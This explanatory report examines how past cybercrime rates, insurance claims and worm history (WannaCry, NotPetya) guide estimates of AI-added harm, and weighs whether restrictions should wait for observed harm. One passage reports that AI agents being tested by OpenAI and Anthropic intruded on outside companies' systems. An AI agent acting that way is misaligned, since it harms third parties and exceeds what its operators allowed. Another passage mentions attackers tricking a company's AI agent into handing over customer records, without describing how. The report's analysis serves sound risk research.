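Insurers received 56,323 claims, 24% more than expected given the mix of policies. Without allowing for that mix, claims appear to have fallen by 10%. The size of the rise is uncertain because the number of excess policies dropped by almost half, and part of that drop may reflect changes in how insurers classify them. If excess claims had stayed at their 2024 level, the total would have been only 8% higher than expected.

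The number of claims is also an imperfect measure of losses. American insurers made a payment on only about a quarter of the 38,496 claims from 2024 that they had closed. Some losses were probably smaller than the deductible, and firms often notify an insurer as a precaution. A large company may notify several insurers about one incident, which would help explain the high rate for excess policies.

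Changes in cover can also change the number of claims when crime hasn't changed. Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims a year, and 40 of them are for losses between $10,000 and $25,000. If it raises the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000, it will pay only 60 claims, even though crime hasn't fallen. The higher deductibles after 2020 would have had this effect. According to S&P Global Ratings, insurers are now expanding some policies to cover more losses from outages at suppliers, so claims could rise even if attacks didn't.

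Cyber losses can also go uncounted when they are covered by policies for other risks. About 85% of the insured losses from NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, fell under property policies that neither explicitly included nor excluded cyberattacks. Insurers have since clarified many of these policies, so some losses once counted as property claims may now appear as cyber claims.

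Insured firms also differ from uninsured ones. Insurers prefer customers with good security, and those customers are disproportionately large firms. If AI mainly helped criminals attack poorly protected small firms, claims data would miss most of the increase. Claims data can also include losses that no criminal caused. Technical failures and human error accounted for a third of the large cyber claims that the insurer Allianz received in 2024.

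The most useful series would follow one type of policy whose deductible and cover stay the same, and count only paid claims from malicious attacks. Insurers could produce this, but most keep detailed claims data private. Figures for recent years would still need revision, because more claims now come from third-party lawsuits, which take longer to settle.

### Should governments cover the largest losses?

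Private insurers can't safely promise to cover an attack that hits a large part of the economy at once. Currat and colleagues suggest that governments may need to provide a backstop, in which the state pays part of the losses above a certain level. In the example with 10,000 policies, if the government paid all claims in excess of total premiums, the shared software failure would cost taxpayers $50 million and the insurer's loss would shrink from $80 million to $30 million. The victims' total losses would not change.

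Several countries already have insurance schemes that could help, but designed them for terrorism. The British, French and Spanish schemes cover physical damage from cyberattacks, while ransomware mostly destroys data and stops work. The German and Dutch schemes also cover non-physical damage. The American scheme pays only if the government certifies an attack as terrorism, which would probably exclude an attack by a gang that exploited a shared flaw for money.

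The main argument for a state backstop is that insurers could offer more cover if they knew the most they could lose. The main objection is that companies and insurers might take less care if they expected the state to pay. Currat and colleagues propose that insurers bear part of every loss and that only firms with strong security qualify. Those conditions would reduce the problem, but strict security rules could shut out the small firms that have the least cover now.

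## Where does reasoning from past rates break down?

Past rates are most likely to miss attacks too large for private insurers to cover, because such attacks are so rare that the records may not contain any.

### Disasters too rare for the records

Suppose an attack that would cost $500 billion has a 2% chance of happening each year. It adds $10 billion a year to expected harm (2% of $500 billion). But the chance of ten years without such an attack is 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82%, so ten years of records would most likely not include one.

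If AI doubles the yearly chance to 4%, expected harm rises by another $10 billion a year, yet there is still a 66% chance of ten years without an event. After such a decade, an analyst who initially considered the 2% and 4% rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 45% chance. Ruling out a 4% rate with 95% confidence would take 74 years without an event.

Past records overstate the expected harm once a rare disaster has happened. If a $500 billion attack has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a ten-year record that includes one such attack averages $50 billion a year. The Instructure breach similarly distorted the 2026 count of people affected by data breaches.

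The problem with this argument is that anyone can make up a 2% chance and a $500 billion cost, and there is no record to check them against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor making a similar objection to estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." The objection is fair when estimates have no evidence behind them, but for some kinds of attack, analysts can narrow the range by studying smaller attacks and near misses.

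### Two worms and a near miss

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads between machines by itself. In the GovAI report *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms that lock, wipe or corrupt data, and found two since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, both in 2017. They attribute the first, WannaCry, to North Korea. Russia aimed the second, NotPetya, at Ukraine, but it spread around the world.

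NotPetya cost roughly $10 billion by one estimate. The main source for that figure is an academic study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies the worm hit directly, and $7.3 billion of lost revenue at other companies that depended on them. The study leaves out governments and Ukrainian firms, which biases its total downward, but rivals may have picked up some of the lost sales, which would bias it upward. A rougher method, based on a Ukrainian minister's statement, gives only $2.6 billion.

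Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. The lower figure extrapolates worldwide from a cost of about £6 million to English hospitals, and they have little confidence in it. In their earlier report with Lukosiute, they cited a high estimate of $10 billion, so figures for one of the best-known attacks differ by a factor of ten.

Two such worms between 2009 and 2025 imply a yearly chance of about 13%. Their combined cost of $11 billion averages about $0.7 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion. With only two events, the 95% range for the yearly chance runs from about 2% to 38%. Even that range assumes the two attacks were independent, but both used hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017, so it might be more accurate to count them as one event.

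Good luck also limited the damage from WannaCry, which contained a kill switch that a security researcher triggered about seven hours into the attack. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of either worm could have done damage on the order of $100 billion in 2017. If WannaCry had cost that much, the yearly average would be about $6.9 billion, ten times higher. Near misses like this one partly support concern about rare disasters, though better security since 2017 would make the same attack harder to repeat.

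### When a shortage of skill ends

Past rates also depend on how many people can carry out an attack. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Then security improved, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. Halstead and Righetti conclude that less-skilled attackers now lack, above all, the ability to develop "elite exploits". These are exceptionally powerful tools for breaking into widely used software without the victim doing anything. If AI supplied that ability, the rate since 2009 would be a poor guide to the future.

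In a survey, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated the effect if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such tools within three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

| Median forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
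| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, with no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance if AI supplies the missing skill | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI supplies the missing skill | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti also built a model that combines attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It gives a smaller increase, roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm. They trust the model more because the damage that respondents expected without further AI progress was about ten times the historical average. This reason is weaker than it seems, because if a few enormous worms account for most of the expected damage, 16 years of records would probably miss them, and the historical average would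 be too low.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely on some questions, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti advise treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The results are also conditional on AI reaching an imagined level of ability, so they don't describe the harm from any existing model. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed its Mythos model. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet the condition if anyone could download it without safeguards.

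The events of 2017 are also some evidence against a sudden change. After the leak, anyone could get the stolen tools for free, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang used them to release a major worm. Halstead and Righetti respond that patches would have made the tools ineffective within about three months, which left amateurs little time. Gangs may also have avoided worms because targeted ransomware makes more money.

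There is less reason to expect a sudden change in ordinary cybercrime, because low-skilled criminals can already buy or copy what they need. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from around August's Black Hat security conference that found AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing existing methods. If that continues, past rates for each type of crime remain a sensible starting point, and the analyst mainly has to estimate how much faster attackers have become.

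Iran and Russia both attacked data centres with physical weapons in 2026, although a cyberattack would have been more precise and probably cheaper. In *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly (2026) suggests that current AI may therefore be of limited use for real attacks. The attacks are weak evidence for this, since a country at war may want to destroy the building.

### Adaptation and crowded markets

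A measurement of uplift describes one moment, but attackers and defenders respond to each other. Halstead and Righetti expect AI that finds and exploits software flaws to increase the danger from worms at first, while users are still installing patches. Defenders might start to benefit after 6 to 12 months, as developers replace old software with versions checked with AI. After that, AI could either increase or reduce the danger.

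Suppose a new model raises harm by 30% for three months and then lowers it by 10% for the next nine. A study in the second month would find a 30% increase and one in the eighth month would find a 10% reduction, even though total harm over the year would be unchanged.

Adaptation can make past rates overestimate future harm as well as underestimate it. Worms were common before 2005, and their damage pushed defenders to improve security. Projecting the rate of those years forward would have predicted far more major worms than appeared. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts expect something similar with AI, because established security measures and policy choices can largely control the risks.

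Criminals also adapt to defences. Hughes and colleagues found forum users adopting AI to make automated activity look more human, so that websites would not recognise and block it. A filter that worked well last year may therefore catch less of this activity now.

Fraudsters also get in each other's way. Imagine that 10,000 people would fall for a certain scam, but only once each, and that every fraudster reaches 100 of them at random:

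| Fraudsters | Victims | Victims per fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 956 | 96 |
| 20 | 1,821 | 91 |
| 100 | 6,340 | 63 |
| 200 | 8,660 | 43 |

Doubling the number of fraudsters from 10 to 20 increases the number of victims by 90%, but doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only 37%, because many of the people the newcomers reach have already lost their money. Economists call this saturation. In a saturated market, a trial that measured how many more people one fraudster could contact with AI would overstate the added harm.

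Hughes and colleagues saw signs of saturation on the forums. Romance scammers thought people had become more suspicious of automated messages, and some went back to slower, more personal scams that brought in more from each victim. Owners of spam websites instead used AI to produce more pages when each page earned less.

Saturation only partly limits the harm AI can add. AI can enlarge the pool of victims by translating a scam into new languages or by fooling people who would have noticed a clumsier attempt. Victims can also lose money more than once. An analyst would need to know how many scammers already compete for victims in each market, and fraud statistics don't include this.

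One argument for relying on past rates is that they already include the results of decades of adaptation between criminals and defenders. This is a good argument as long as both sides keep adapting at roughly their old relative speeds. It is less convincing if AI lets attackers exploit a new flaw within hours while organisations still take weeks to install the patch.

### Harms with no category

Officials sort crimes into categories they chose before anyone used AI agents. If an attacker tricks a company's AI agent into handing over customer records, the company may report a data breach, or it may report nothing because nobody broke into its network. Hughes and colleagues found almost no practical discussion of such attacks on the forums up to the end of 2025. They suggest one reason is that most businesses had not yet managed to automate their work with agents. The past rate is therefore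 low partly because there was little to attack, and Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets to appear if businesses succeed in automating their work this way.

Some intrusions may have no criminal behind them. According to Connolly, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents they were testing had intruded on outside companies' systems, though Connolly suspects that the headlines were partly marketing. Police statistics count offences, so they might leave out such an incident even if it did serious damage, because it is unclear who, if anyone, committed an offence.

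AI could also increase crime without any criminal using it, and a survey of how criminals use AI would not measure that increase. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility that AI's largest effect on cybercrime will come through the job market, if layoffs push skilled programmers into fraud and hacking.

Many losses from new kinds of cybercrime would still appear in the overall totals. For example, a victim can report money stolen through a hijacked AI agent. Officials can also add categories, as the FBI did when it began to label complaints that mention AI. But a new category has no past rate, so it takes several years to become useful as a baseline.

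### How the baseline changes the impression

The worm model's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion in added damage a year is 0.2% to 2% of the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime, but 1.2 to 12 times the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced for 2025. The same estimate might therefore seem negligible or alarming to a reader who sees only one of these comparisons.

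Stating the added harm in dollars as well as a percentage removes most of this effect. Choosing the baseline before knowing the result also helps. Percentages are still worth reporting, because a 20% rise in incidents can overwhelm a busy response team whatever the worldwide total is.

The comparison with $500 billion is also flawed because the two figures count different things. The worm estimates include sales that companies lost because a supplier was out of action, while Lukosiute and colleagues exclude such indirect costs. Under their rules, at least $7.3 billion of the $9.1 billion in the NotPetya study would not count.

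The loss total also excludes the value of stolen trade secrets, damage to national security and the loss of trust in online services. It includes what a company spends investigating a spy's intrusion, but not what the stolen designs were worth. Even the victim may not know their worth, because it can take years to learn what the spies took and how they used it. The total also leaves out distress. A person who loses $20,000 in a romance scam may suffer far more than one who loses the same amount to card fraud, but both add $20,000 to the total. Someone who gives up online banking out of fear also loses a useful service, even if no criminal ever contacted them.

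Uncounted harm distorts the percentage only if it rises at a different rate from counted harm, which it may. Suppose each is worth $500 billion a year, and AI raises counted harm by 2% and uncounted harm by 20%. The statistics would show a 2% rise, but total harm would have risen by 11%. AI could plausibly have an uneven effect like this, since the most serious case among the accounts Anthropic banned was espionage.

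### Should restrictions wait for observed harm?

These weaknesses matter most to people who must decide whether to restrict AI before it has visibly added much harm. Casper and colleagues collect several statements in favour of waiting for better evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. Governor Gavin Newsom said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier Californian AI safety bill. Bommasani and 16 co-authors wanted strong evidence before policymakers adopted "highly committal" rules, which leaves room for lighter ones.

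Supporters of waiting also point out that restrictions have drawbacks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, limits on harmful uses can slow the development of defensive tools, such as agents that find flaws before attackers do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warn that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. If so, there may be more time to respond than test results suggest.

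Casper and colleagues reply that demanding observed harm favours dangers that have happened before and are easy to measure. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped engineers to disregard safety warnings before it broke apart on its tenth. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that evidence includes theory and simulation as well as past harm. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the enormous damage it would do. The comparison supports using theory, but physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion far more reliably than anyone can forecast what criminals will do.

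Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics in the 1960s. This comparison is less helpful, because by 1965 the industry was denying strong existing evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the dispute over AI and cybercrime is about what to do before such evidence exists. Their point about who holds the evidence is stronger. AI companies decide what to publish about misuse of their own models, so it makes little sense to delay a disclosure rule until the information it would produce is available.

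In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away and urged organisations to act rather than wait, according to *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The agencies may have secret evidence for the warning, but outsiders can't check it.

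Waiting for observed harm before acting makes sense only if harm becomes visible soon after it begins, the first serious harm is small enough to bear, and governments or companies can still reverse course. Ordinary fraud meets the last two conditions fairly well but the first one poorly, because AI might have to add about $10 billion to a single year's FBI-reported losses before the rise stood out. People who want observed harm therefore have to accept evidence other than crime totals, such as investigations of individual attacks. A worm that spread around the world in a day would be visible almost at once, but it could do too much damage to bear and leave no time to reverse course.

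Anyone reasoning from past rates also has to account for existing restrictions. Hughes and colleagues concluded that the safeguards on commercial chatbots had made it meaningfully harder for criminals to use them on a large scale. The limited harm they observed up to 2025 therefore can't show that chatbots would be harmless without safeguards.

The case for acting early depends on capability tests and risk models predicting real harm well enough to justify a restriction, and on the restriction reducing that harm. Even specialists are unsure how much restrictions would help. In the worm survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk compared with releasing a model openly. But individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected only a small effect.

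The restriction must also cost less than the harm it prevents. In the example of the $500 billion attack, AI added $10 billion a year to expected harm. A restriction that removed half of that increase would be worth $5 billion a year. If AI had raised the yearly chance from 2% to only 2.2%, the same restriction would be worth $500 million. At a cost of $2 billion a year, it would be worthwhile only in the first case, and no one could tell from ten years of crime records which case applied.

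One compromise is an "if-then" commitment, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its model reaches a stated level of ability. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents these commitments as a response to capabilities that advance faster than evidence of harm. The number of companies with voluntary safety frameworks had doubled in a year. Such a commitment avoids restricting models that can't do much damage and doesn't require waiting for an attack. But it relies on tests to identify dangerous models, so it won't satisfy people who doubt that test results predict crime.

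The timing of a restriction matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Any restriction on releasing these models has to come before the harm, whereas a company that offers a model only through its own service can withdraw it after the first serious attack.
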